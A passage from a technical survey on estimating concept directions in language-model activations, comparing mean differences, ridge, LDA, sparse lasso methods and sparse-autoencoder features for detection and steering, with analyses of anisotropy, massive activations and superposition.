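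But LDA exploits the correlation by using the coordinates that the concept doesn't shift as suppressors, like the heartbeat sensor. With ρ = 0.1 and a shift of half a standard deviation, each of the other 4,086 coordinates gets a weight about 1/400 as large as the weights on the ten that shift, with the opposite sign. Dropping these small weights lowers the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.79, so a discriminant can need thousands of neurons even when the concept shifts very few.

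The useful assumption is therefore that Σ_W⁻¹Δμ itself is sparse. Cai and Liu (2011), in *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis*, estimate this product without estimating Σ_W⁻¹. With S the sample covariance and Δμ the sample mean difference, they solve

minimize ‖w‖₁ subject to |(Sw − Δμ)_j| ≤ λ for every j.

This is a linear program with d unknowns, and it does not require S to be invertible. The discriminant can be sparse even when neither Σ_W⁻¹ nor Δμ is. In the two-dimensional example, if the mean difference were equal to the first column of Σ_W, (1.69, 1.92), the discriminant would be (1, 0). The best detector would use only the first coordinate, although the concept moves the second one more.

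Cai and Liu prove that the error rate approaches that of LDA with the true means and covariance if the number of nonzero weights grows more slowly than √(n/log d). They also assume classes of comparable size and eigenvalues of Σ_W within fixed bounds. With 1,000 examples and d = 4,096, √(n/log d) is about 11. This is only a rough guide to how few weights can be nonzero, because the theorem is about limits. A second theorem allows many small weights if the sum of their absolute values is small enough.

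Mai, Zou and Yuan proposed a simpler route, which uses the fact that least squares on the labels gives the LDA direction. They add an L1 penalty to that regression:

minimize 1/(2(n − 2)) · Σ_i (y_i − wᵀ(h_i − h̄))² + λ‖w‖₁,

where h̄ is the average activation and y_i is a centred numerical label. Standard lasso software solves this, as in the package *TULIP* (2019). Kolar and Liu (2013), in *Optimal Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Discriminant Analysis*, worked out when it finds exactly the right set T of s coordinates. Up to a constant that depends on the covariance and a very slowly growing factor, s·log(d − s) examples are enough. For s = 10 and d = 4,096 that is 83 times the constant, whereas plain LDA needs more than 4,096 examples even to be defined.

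Two conditions must hold. No nonzero weight may be too small, and the coordinates outside T must not resemble those inside it too closely. The second is called the irrepresentable condition. If we regress any coordinate outside T on the coordinates in T and add up the slopes, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding true weight, the total must be below 1 in absolute value. This condition is easy to violate. If two relevant coordinates with positive weights are uncorrelated, and an irrelevant one has a correlation of 0.6 with each, all with variance 1, the total is 1.2. The lasso can then select the irrelevant coordinate because a single weight on it can partly replace the weights on the two relevant ones. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) notes that the condition becomes restrictive in high dimensions.

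The irrepresentable condition matters less for detecting a concept than for claiming that a particular set of neurons encodes it. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that under weaker conditions the lasso still selects all the important variables with high probability, though it may add others. A detector can tolerate a few extra neurons, and Cai and Liu's guarantee about error rates doesn't assume the irrepresentable condition.

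None of these methods gives a new steering direction. Cai and Liu's constraint keeps Sw close to Δμ, so their filter's pattern, like LDA's, points nearly along the mean difference.

### An L1 penalty depends on the axes

Suppose someone rotates the activations, replacing each h with Qh for a rotation matrix Q. The mean difference becomes QΔμ and the covariance becomes QΣ_WQᵀ. For the ridge family,

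(QΣ_WQᵀ + λI)⁻¹QΔμ = Q(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

so the direction rotates with the data and every score stays the same. The same holds for the mean difference and LDA, the two ends of the family.

The L1 norm changes under rotation. A unit vector along one axis has ‖w‖₁ = 1, but after a random rotation in d = 4,096 dimensions its L1 norm is about √(2d/π) = 51. The lasso penalty is then 51 times as large, although the direction and its scores are the same. A lasso therefore helps only when the concept is sparse in the axes on which the activations are recorded. Any single concept can be made sparse by rotating the axes so that one of them lies along it, so for the lasso to be a good default, many concepts have to be sparse in the same axes.

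Neurons inside a feed-forward block are plausible candidates for such axes. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them would change what the network computes. The residual stream's coordinates are weaker candidates. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains why one can rotate the stream without changing the output of a modern transformer. The normalization step divides an activation by its root mean square, which a rotation does not change, and the matrices that read from and write to the stream can absorb the rotation if all layers use the same one.

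Training may still favour some axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that normalization also has a separate gain for each coordinate, and that preferred axes appear in practice. Earlier work attributes these axes to Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales each parameter's update separately. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), researchers had described these axes only as coordinates with unusual statistics and had not found a function for them.

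De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most correlated coordinate of another, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences. If the axes were arbitrary, randomly rotating one model's activations would make no difference. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, falling for every pair of models. Matches with brain scans of people reading the same sentences also fell, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. So did matches with linguistic features such as grammaticality and the emotional tone of words. However, the best rotation they found did better than the original axes.

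*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion from nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy failed completely on another, but after a single rotation of the activations it explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations between copies looked uniformly random. Both results can hold if the residual axes are close to random, with a small, consistent deviation. De Varda and colleagues' difference of 0.02 is real, but it gives little reason to expect that truthfulness or sentiment lies along a handful of residual coordinates. A lasso on residual activations may do worse than ridge, so one should compare the two on held-out data.

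### Directions from a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn better axes from unlabelled activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of feature values z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation:

z = σ(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the number of nonzero entries of z or on their sum. The SAEs in these studies have between 16,000 and about a million features. Typically, about 10 to 100 of them are nonzero on any token.

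If a concept corresponds to s of these features, and the conditions of lasso theory hold for z, we need labels only to identify those s features. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 4,096 neurons to 131,072 features raises it by only about 42%. However, no theorem guarantees that the dictionary contains the concept.

Each feature has two vectors of length d, a row of E that acts as a filter and a column of D that acts as a pattern. If an SAE learned the two directions of the two-dimensional example exactly, its decoder columns would be v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). Because these directions overlap, the encoder needs the row (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to u, to recover the coefficient of v from h. As a detector, this row has an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the column v.

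For steering, however, the column is better than the row, because adding it to h raises the concept's coefficient by 1 and leaves the nuisance coefficient unchanged. Adding the row raises the concept's coefficient by 1.56 and lowers the nuisance coefficient by 0.94. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the same reason, citing Haufe and colleagues, for using the decoder vectors as the features' directions.

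A mean difference can also pass through the dictionary. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) subtracts the average z of texts in other languages from the average z of texts in the target language, and uses the result as a steering vector. Call this difference Δz. Decoding it gives

D·Δz = Δμ − (difference of the average reconstruction errors).

So if one keeps all the SAE's features, the result is the ordinary mean difference minus whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Only selecting a subset of the features gives a different kind of result. The simplest way to select them is to keep the largest entries of |Δz|. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks features by the mutual information between their firing and the label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) searches for good sets of k features by extending each of the 50 best sets of k − 1 features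 with each of the 500 best single features. *LangFIR* (2026) uses only monolingual text to look for features specific to one language.

### Whether dictionary features improve probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, on 113 two-class datasets that ranged from front-page headlines to logical entailment. They took Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token, kept the 16 or 128 SAE features with the largest |Δz|, and fitted a lasso logistic regression to them. They compared this with ridge logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all on the raw activations.

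Their comparison imitates what a careful user would do. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test scores. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average gain from SAE probes when they varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, even though sparsity would be expected to help most with few examples. SAE probes also did no better than ridge logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were flipped. The probes did better with less sparsity, improving both when they used more features and when the SAE let more features fire at once.

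An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It summarized each text by the maximum of each SAE feature over all tokens, and the baseline used the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations. That makes the baseline poor if the coordinates have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, across 60 datasets, taking maxima raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they gave the baselines a learned weighting of tokens instead of maxima, the rate fell to 8.7%.

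The SAE probes did succeed on one dataset, which contained sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Measured against that vote, a single SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical text was about as accurate as the ridge probe overall and clearly more accurate on the disputed sentences. This is probably because a classifier with one feature has almost no capacity to fit systematic labelling errors. That is an advantage of sparsity, although one has to find the right feature first.

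These datasets may just not be about the concepts the models use. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules that out by using artificial data, where the true features are known. Linear probes trained on two million labelled activations detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.974. The best SAE reached about 0.88. The probes had far more labels than anyone would have in practice, so the comparison doesn't test performance on small samples. But it shows that the SAE's dictionary is an imperfect copy of the true features even when they are exactly linear.

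### Filtering a mean difference

For steering, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use an SAE to clean up the examples before estimating a direction. They keep the k features with the largest |Δz|, set the others to zero, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error. The mean difference of the cleaned activations is then

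Δμ − Σ_(j not kept) Δz_j·D_j,

where D_j is the decoder column of feature j. The filter removes many small differences between the classes. If those come from sampling error, removing them should help. A confound is safe from the filter, because a feature that differs strongly between the classes has a large Δz_j whatever the reason for the difference.

They tested six concepts, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts each in Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate is the rise in the share of outputs that show the intended behaviour. These are the averages of their published rates over the six concepts, in percentage points:

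| Features kept, out of 131,072 | Mean difference | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All (no filter) | 19.7 | 17.3 |
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 12.3 |
| 5,000 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| 2,000 | 21.7 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | 23.3 | 13.7 |

Zhao and colleagues report that filtering improves the mean difference on five concepts and the probe on four, but they compare the unfiltered vector with the filtered vector at the best of four values of k. At any fixed k, the filtered probe does worse on average than the unfiltered one. The filtered mean difference does better at three of the four values, but this is only weak evidence for filtering because the largest gain is 11 more successes in 300 prompts.

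They also added the discarded features back in increasing amounts, and success generally fell. Large amounts of these features are evidently harmful, but the unfiltered mean difference contains them only at their normal strength, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering helps.

### Choosing features for steering

Single SAE features got a bad reputation for steering after they performed worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for controlling what a model writes about. One explanation is that people had picked the wrong features. A feature may fire on a topic but have little influence on the output, so in 2025 Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed selecting features by an output score, which measures their effect on what the model writes.

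Jørgensen and Hansen tested this along with a second explanation, that the features had bad labels. Language models generate the commonly used labels from texts on which a feature fires. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and the tags users had given them. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the feature fires predicts the tag. They dropped tags with few posts and features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best matches.

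Gemma-2-9B was steered by fixing the chosen feature at a value α on every token, which adds (α − z_j)·D_j to the activation. Another language model rated the answers for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. On several forums the ratings came close to those of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, though prompting still did better.

The output score added little. Features chosen only for how well they detect a tag were already good at producing that topic, and SAEs with more active features steered about as well as very sparse ones. Jørgensen and Hansen call this surprising, since a correlation doesn't guarantee an effect. But their selection favours this result, because they started with a long list of tags and kept the pairs that matched best. The result shows that a feature which fits a topic closely can steer towards it, but someone who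 needs a direction for a particular concept may find that the dictionary covers it poorly.

### Missing, split and absorbed features

A dictionary may lack the concept. Training favors features that help reconstruct common text, so rare concepts tend to be left out. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that their rule of dropping rare tags helped for this reason. They also cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so a concept's absence from one dictionary is only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

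The dictionary may also divide a concept among several features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that larger SAEs may learn narrower, combined concepts because this lets fewer features fire at once. Making the dictionary bigger therefore doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's tests on GPT-2, the accuracy of a one-feature probe didn't rise steadily with dictionary size, and the pattern varied by dataset.

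Kantamneni and colleagues found what looks like a split feature. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts, but only 0.64 after they translated the texts into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and the English training data could not have revealed this problem. Their SAE probes also often did worse than ridge logistic regression on eight datasets whose test conditions differed from the training conditions. Removing features that a language model rated as irrelevant recovered only a little of the loss.

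Absorption is a subtler failure. Because every dog is an animal, an SAE can add the animal direction to the decoder column for "dog" and leave the "animal" feature off on texts about dogs. The reconstruction is just as good, with one fewer active feature. The "animal" feature then looks right on most texts but fails to fire on texts about dogs, for no apparent reason.

The usual remedy for splitting and absorption is to use more features. This improves detection, as the gain from 16 to 128 features shows, but it also requires more examples, which weakens the original reason for sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues found that raw activations were still the safer choice for detection. Steering may suffer less from absorption, because the gaps are in when the encoder activates the "animal" feature, and the decoder column for "animal" can still point in the right direction.

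## How anisotropy affects each estimator

The largest within-class variance is 17 times the smallest in the two-dimensional example, and about a billion times the smallest in the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues measured. The mean difference doesn't correct for unequal variances, LDA divides by every variance, and the ridge family corrects only for variances well above λ. How much these differences matter depends on which directions have high or low variance and how the concept direction aligns with them.

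### A long mean or a long cloud

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words. If activations pointed equally in all directions, this average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, so the activations occupy a narrow cone.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the average cosine similarity between activations into one term per coordinate. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for about 99% of the average. That coordinate's mean in the final layer was 180, while the other coordinates averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

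A narrow cone tells us less about the shape of the cloud than one might expect. Let m be the mean of all activations. Two independent activations have an average inner product of ‖m‖², and the average squared length is ‖m‖² + tr(Σ_h), so

average cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + tr(Σ_h)).

A cosine near 1 means that the mean is long compared with the scatter around it. That scatter can be round or extremely elongated. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports both cases among 21 language models. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both had an average cosine of 0.99, but covering 98% of the variance took 3,477 principal components in OPT and only two in Qwen.

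For concept directions, the long mean is mostly harmless. Both class means contain m, so it cancels in Δμ, and it adds the same constant wᵀm to every score. The long cloud does not cancel, because the variance of the score is wᵀΣ_W w. A mean difference used as a detector should thus lose much less in a model like OPT than in one like Qwen, although the average cosine can't tell them apart. (These are total variances over text in ten languages. The within-class variance for a particular concept can be less extreme.)

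### Massive activations

Much of the elongation can come from very few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes single coordinates whose magnitudes exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA-2-7B, these occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,557 and varies by only 141 across texts. Setting these values to zero in one layer destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses them as constants.

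Most recent models also have massive activations. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of 24 models met the same criterion. The largest activation was about 700,000 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but between 100 and 1,000 in Qwen3.5 models. Models also differ greatly in how much they depend on these values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reported that setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced their appearance to a single input channel of one feed-forward block.

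A value that hardly varies between texts can still create a lot of variance between tokens. Take a text of 4,096 tokens in LLaMA-2-7B, and count only the first token, with values of 2,557 and −1,507 in the two coordinates. It adds

(2,557² + 1,507²) / 4,096 ≈ 2,150

to the variance along one direction. If each of the 4,096 coordinates otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is generous by Sun and colleagues' measurements, they add 1,024 in total. One token thus accounts for two thirds of the variance. This fits a pattern in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025): models with very large activations in their middle layers needed one or two components to explain 50–90% of the variance there, and models without them needed hundreds.

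Using the activation at the last token of a text usually avoids this problem. Averaging over all tokens doesn't, because the first token then adds 2,557/T to the affected coordinate in a text of T tokens. If the texts with the concept have 20 tokens and those without it have 25, the difference in length alone adds about 26 to that coordinate of the mean difference. Under the same assumption, an entire ordinary activation has a norm of only about 32. Leaving out the first token and the other affected tokens works better than any choice of estimator.

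### Three variances

To see what a long cloud does to each estimator, take three perpendicular directions with within-class variances of 100, 1 and 0.01. Let the mean difference have components 1, 1 and 0.1 along them. In the eigenvector formula for the ridge family, each component of w is c_k/(e_k + λ), which gives:

| Estimator | Components of w | AUROC | Cosine with Δμ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
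| Mean difference | (1, 1, 0.1) | 0.56 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.01, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| LDA | (0.01, 1, 10) | 0.84 | 0.14 |

Each direction k contributes c_k²/e_k to D², the total evidence for detecting the concept. In this example, the contributions are 0.01, 1 and 1. The first direction is nearly useless for detection, but it supplies 99% of the variance of the mean difference's score. The second and third directions contribute equally to LDA's score. Because activations vary so little along the third, LDA gives it ten times the weight of the second. As a result, 99% of LDA's squared length lies in the third direction, where the concept moves activations by only 0.1.

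This makes LDA a strange choice for steering. Moving an activation along the LDA direction by the length of Δμ shifts it 14 standard deviations in the third direction. Adding Δμ shifts it by 0.1, 1 and 1 standard deviations in the three directions, the same shift the concept produces.

Ridge with λ = 1 suppresses the first direction but loses the evidence in the third. How much it loses depends on λ. The average variance τ is a sensible value of λ in many experiments, but here one direction dominates the average and raises τ to 33.7. With λ set to that value, the AUROC is only 0.63.

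### When each estimator fails

Changing one thing at a time in this example shows what each estimator relies on. The table gives AUROCs.

| Situation | Mean difference | Ridge, λ = 1 | LDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Strong signal where variance is high: Δμ = (10, 1, 0.1) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Signal only where variance is low: Δμ = (0, 0, 0.1), means from 100 examples per class | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
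| Third variance is really 1, but the estimate is 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

When the signal lies in high-variance directions, the mean difference detects the concept fairly well if the concept shifts activations by an amount comparable to their spread. LDA still detects it best, but its cosine with Δμ falls to 0.03, so it is almost useless as an estimate of the displacement.

**Signal in low-variance directions.** The mean difference would find this concept exactly if it used the true means. With 100 examples per class, its typical error along the first direction is √(100 · 2/100) = 1.4, which is 14 times the real signal. The table assumes errors of one standard deviation in the first two components. Ridge fails almost as badly because λ = 1 is far above the variance where the signal lies. With λ = 0.01, it would reach 0.74. The same error harms steering, because adding the estimated vector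 moves activations almost entirely in an irrelevant direction.

When the anisotropy in the sample covariance is noise, LDA's largest weight comes from an underestimated variance. A hundredfold underestimate is plausible. With 1.1 examples per dimension, the Marchenko–Pastur formula puts the smallest sample variance of an isotropic distribution at about 1/460 of the true value. Estimating a variance of 1 as 0.01 has little effect on ridge when λ is about 1, because 0.01 + λ and 1 + λ then differ only by a factor of two.

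Real activations can combine these cases. In Gemma-3-12B, Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, while the best ridge direction reached 0.97–0.98. But the mean difference steered truthfulness in Gemma about as strongly as in Qwen, and more strongly than in LLaMA, with a similar side effect. They infer that the mean difference has a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers the model.

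Timkey and van Schijndel provide independent evidence that later computation can ignore a direction of high variance. They set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers of four models. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The collapse that Sun and colleagues saw doesn't contradict this, because they intervened in an early layer and the model depended only on the constant part of the massive activations.

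### Centring, standardizing and removing components

*Mean-centring* subtracts m from every activation. With two labelled classes, this changes neither the mean difference, since (μ₁ − m) − (μ₀ − m) = Δμ, nor Σ_W. It matters when someone has only examples with the concept and steers with their average, μ₁. At an average cosine of 0.99, the mean is about ten times as long as the typical scatter, so μ₁ would mostly push along m, whatever the concept. Subtracting m leaves the part specific to these examples.

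The direction of μ₁ − m depends on where m comes from. If m is the average of a labelled set with a share π of positive examples, then μ₁ − m = (1 − π)Δμ, which points along the mean difference. If m comes from general text, μ₁ − m also contains every other difference between the concept's examples and general text, such as length or style. Subtracting the same constant from every activation leaves the differences between them unchanged, but centring each class on its own mean removes Δμ completely.

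*Standardizing* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This is reversible, so it leaves LDA's scores unchanged. The mean difference in standardized coordinates gives the same scores as diagonal LDA if the standard deviations are computed within classes. Standardizing works well when a few coordinates dominate, as with massive activations, and poorly when the highest-variance directions are mixtures of many coordinates. It also inflates coordinates with very little variance, which may contain mostly noise. Full whitening inflates every low-variance direction, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that ZCA whitening made their ridge probe worse.

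The standard deviations should come from the kind of token that the probe will read. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest massive activation gives its coordinate a standard deviation of 40 if the sample consists of whole 4,096-token texts. A value of 0.5 would be more appropriate for ordinary tokens, so standardizing makes the coordinate 80 times too small there. This nearly removes whatever the coordinate represents at those tokens, at least for a mean difference or a penalized probe.

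*Removing top principal components* deletes information. In the three-variance example, projecting out the first direction turns Δμ into (0, 1, 0.1), which has an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.71 with the original. Ridge with λ = 1 gives almost the same values. The similarity can extend to real models. If two components hold 98% of the variance, the others have an average variance of about 0.02τ, so ridge with λ = τ suppresses those two and barely changes a typical other component.

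The difference shows when the concept is in the top components. With Δμ = (10, 1, 0.1), removing the first component deletes 90% of the displacement's length, and even LDA can then reach only 0.84 instead of 0.89. Two findings point in opposite directions on how likely this is:

- Holmström and colleagues trained probes to tell ten languages apart in BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. In the layers where two components held nearly all the variance, probes on those components were at chance, and probes on the remainder were 96–99% accurate. Removing the top components would have cost nothing.
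- *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) argues that coordinates which distinguish subject domains naturally have large activations, and its steering method edits only a small set of such coordinates. Removing them would delete the signal.

The data used to compute the principal components also matters. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, the two directions of greatest variance separated true from false, so removing them would have removed that separation. Subtracting each class's mean from its activations before computing the components avoids this mistake, because the difference between the class means no longer contributes to the variance.

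The number of components to remove has no good default. Mu and Viswanath, who proposed the method for word vectors, suggested d/100, which is 41 when d = 4,096, although the problem in Qwen3-8B is confined to two components. They had reason to think removal was safe, since *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that the dominant directions they saw encoded word frequency, not meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the remedies by how well cosines between word activations matched human judgments of similarity. Standardizing was the most reliable. Subtracting the mean helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also had very large variance. Removing seven components generally worked but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Because the test measures similarity between words, it supports standardizing for detection only indirectly,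 and it does not measure steering.

### Cosine similarity between directions

Anisotropy means that the cosine between two unrelated concept directions may not be close to zero, even though the common mean has cancelled. It would be close to zero in thousands of dimensions with equal variance. This matters because researchers often compare concept directions by their cosine and treat a value near zero as evidence that the concepts are unrelated.

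Suppose someone assigns labels at random and computes a mean difference. Its expected value is zero, so the estimate is pure sampling error, and that error is largest where the variance is largest. For two such estimates from independent samples, the typical size of the cosine is roughly

√tr(Σ_h²) / tr(Σ_h).

The typical cosine similarity between two meaningless directions, ignoring sign, is 1/√d when all components have equal variance, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. If two equally large components hold 98% of the variance, it is 0.69, so the directions can look closely related.

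Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map to carry mean differences from one model into another, then compared them with the second model's own mean difference. When they shuffled the first model's labels, the 95th percentile of the cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 over the 12 combinations of model pair and concept. If variance were equal across 4,000 dimensions, it would be about 0.03. A cosine of 0.5 can therefore be strong evidence in one model and no evidence in another, and shuffling the labels takes little compute and shows which case applies.

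A low cosine can also mislead. Sadeghi and Becker transferred sentiment directions from LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma. These directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they steered Gemma's sentiment the right way, with 72% and 70% of the mean difference's effect. With regularized directions instead of plain mean differences, the cosines were always positive and reached 0.50 and 0.64. A large irrelevant component in Gemma's mean difference would explain both results.

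For detectors, the correlation between two scores within a class is more informative:

w₁ᵀΣ_W w₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣ_W w₁ · w₂ᵀΣ_W w₂).

In the three-variance example, Δμ and the version without its first component have a cosine of 0.71, but their scores correlate at only 0.10, because the first direction produces nearly all the variation in Δμ's scores and none in the other vector's. For steering, it is better to compare how adding each vector changes the model's output.

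### What a steering strength means

At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, activations have a length of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Adding a vector of length 5 is therefore a drastic change in the LLaMA model and a negligible one in the Gemma model, so a steering coefficient reported for one model is a poor guide to the right coefficient for another.

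Sadeghi and Becker scaled the push by the length of the activation. A push of 10% of that length produced similar side effects in LLaMA and Qwen, but the side effect in Gemma was about 100 times larger, so they had to use 1% there. This is likely because much of the length of Gemma's activations comes from a large mean or a few dominant coordinates. A tenth of that length can far exceed the ordinary variation that later layers respond to.

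Activation length also varies between tokens of the same text. In LLaMA-2-7B, the first token's activation has a length of nearly 3,000, about 90 times that of an ordinary token. The next block normalizes its input by that length, so adding a fixed vector has far less influence at the first token.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) measure steering strength by the gap between the class means along the steering direction. A coefficient of 1 moves an activation by one such gap. The coefficient means the same thing if a model's activations are all 1,000 times larger, and a constant mean shared by both classes doesn't affect it. They used this measure with logistic-regression directions in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, and report that those directions lay close to the mean difference.

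When the mean-difference and LDA directions lie far apart, scaling each push to the class gap along its direction makes the mean-difference push longer, as in Marks and Tegmark's test. In the three-variance example, the gap is 1.42 along the mean difference and 0.20 along LDA, a factor of seven. Scaling by standard deviation makes the pushes even more unequal, at 7.1 and 0.14, a factor of 50.

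## How superposition affects each estimator

In the two-dimensional example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the only nuisance feature. With a second nuisance feature along a different line, no direction would be perpendicular to both. The same problem arises in any layer that represents more features than it has dimensions.

In the earlier example, v₁, v₂ and v₃ are unit vectors 120° apart in a plane. They sum to zero, so for any filter w the responses wᵀv₁, wᵀv₂ and wᵀv₃ also sum to zero. If the response to v₁ is 1, the other two must total −1, so they can't both be 0. They could be −½ each, for example, or 0 and −1.

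A similar limit holds on average in any number of dimensions. Let there be m features with directions u₁, …, u_m, and give each its own filter w_i, scaled so that w_iᵀu_i = 1. Put all the responses w_iᵀu_j into an m × m matrix. Its trace is m and its rank is at most d. The squared trace of a matrix is at most its rank times the sum of its squared entries, so the squared responses sum to at least m²/d. The diagonal accounts for m of that, which leaves

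average squared response to another feature ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, a filter's typical response to another feature is at least 0.0153. If the features are random unit vectors and each is used as its own filter, the typical response is 1/√d ≈ 0.0156. So no method of estimating filters can improve on random directions by more than about 2%, averaged over all features. A network can still give an important concept a direction with little overlap, but other concepts then have to overlap more.

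### Interference in a score

Suppose we know v exactly and use it as the filter. The score is

vᵀh = y + Σ_j z_j·(vᵀu_j) + noise,

where the sum runs over the active nuisance features, and its value is the interference. If the directions are random unit vectors, each vᵀu_j has mean 0 and variance 1/d. With k active features of strength 1 the variances add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of

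√(k/d),

or 0.16 for k = 100 and d = 4,096. The concept itself adds 1 to the score, so the AUROC is above 0.9999. A hundred unrelated features of ordinary strength are therefore no obstacle to detecting a concept of the same strength. If the concept is only a tenth as strong as the others, the AUROC drops to 0.67.

LDA can reduce some of this interference. Among filters with wᵀv = 1, it gives the smallest within-class variance. For independent nuisance features that variance is

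Σ_j s_j·(wᵀu_j)² + σ²‖w‖²,

where s_j is the variance of z_j and σ² is the noise variance. A feature that is present with probability p and strength a has s_j = a²p(1 − p). LDA therefore lowers the response to frequent or strong features and mostly ignores the others.

Adding 400 features with variance 1 each to the background of 100 active rare features raises the standard deviation of the mean difference's score from 0.16 to 0.35, which lowers its AUROC to 0.98. A filter perpendicular to all 400 loses only a tenth of v's squared length and brings the standard deviation back to about 0.16.

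If the background consists of 100,000 equally strong and equally frequent features, its covariance is close to a multiple of the identity, so LDA points nearly along v. Even with the true covariance, LDA reduces the interference only from 0.156 to 0.153, which is the limit from the rank argument. So if superposition is the main source of overlap, covariance correction helps mostly in a few hundred high-variance directions. A ridge probe already corrects for those, so plain LDA can improve on it only slightly.

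Rare features remain a problem for every linear estimator. A feature with strength 10 that occurs in one text in 10,000 has a variance of only 0.01, so LDA does little to suppress it. If its direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the filter, it changes the score by 0.5 whenever it occurs. This hardly affects the AUROC, but it matters for a monitor that processes millions of texts and needs a very low false alarm rate.

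### Estimating the mean difference from a small sample

Interference also gets into the estimate of the direction. The expected squared error of the mean difference is tr(Σ_W)·(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), and each active feature of unit length adds about 1 to the trace. With k = 100 and n examples per class, the error is 200/n, whatever the number of dimensions. It is almost perpendicular to v, so

cosine with v ≈ 1/√(1 + 200/n).

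The same error makes the vector longer, which raises the standard deviation of its score to √((k/d)(1 + 200/n)).

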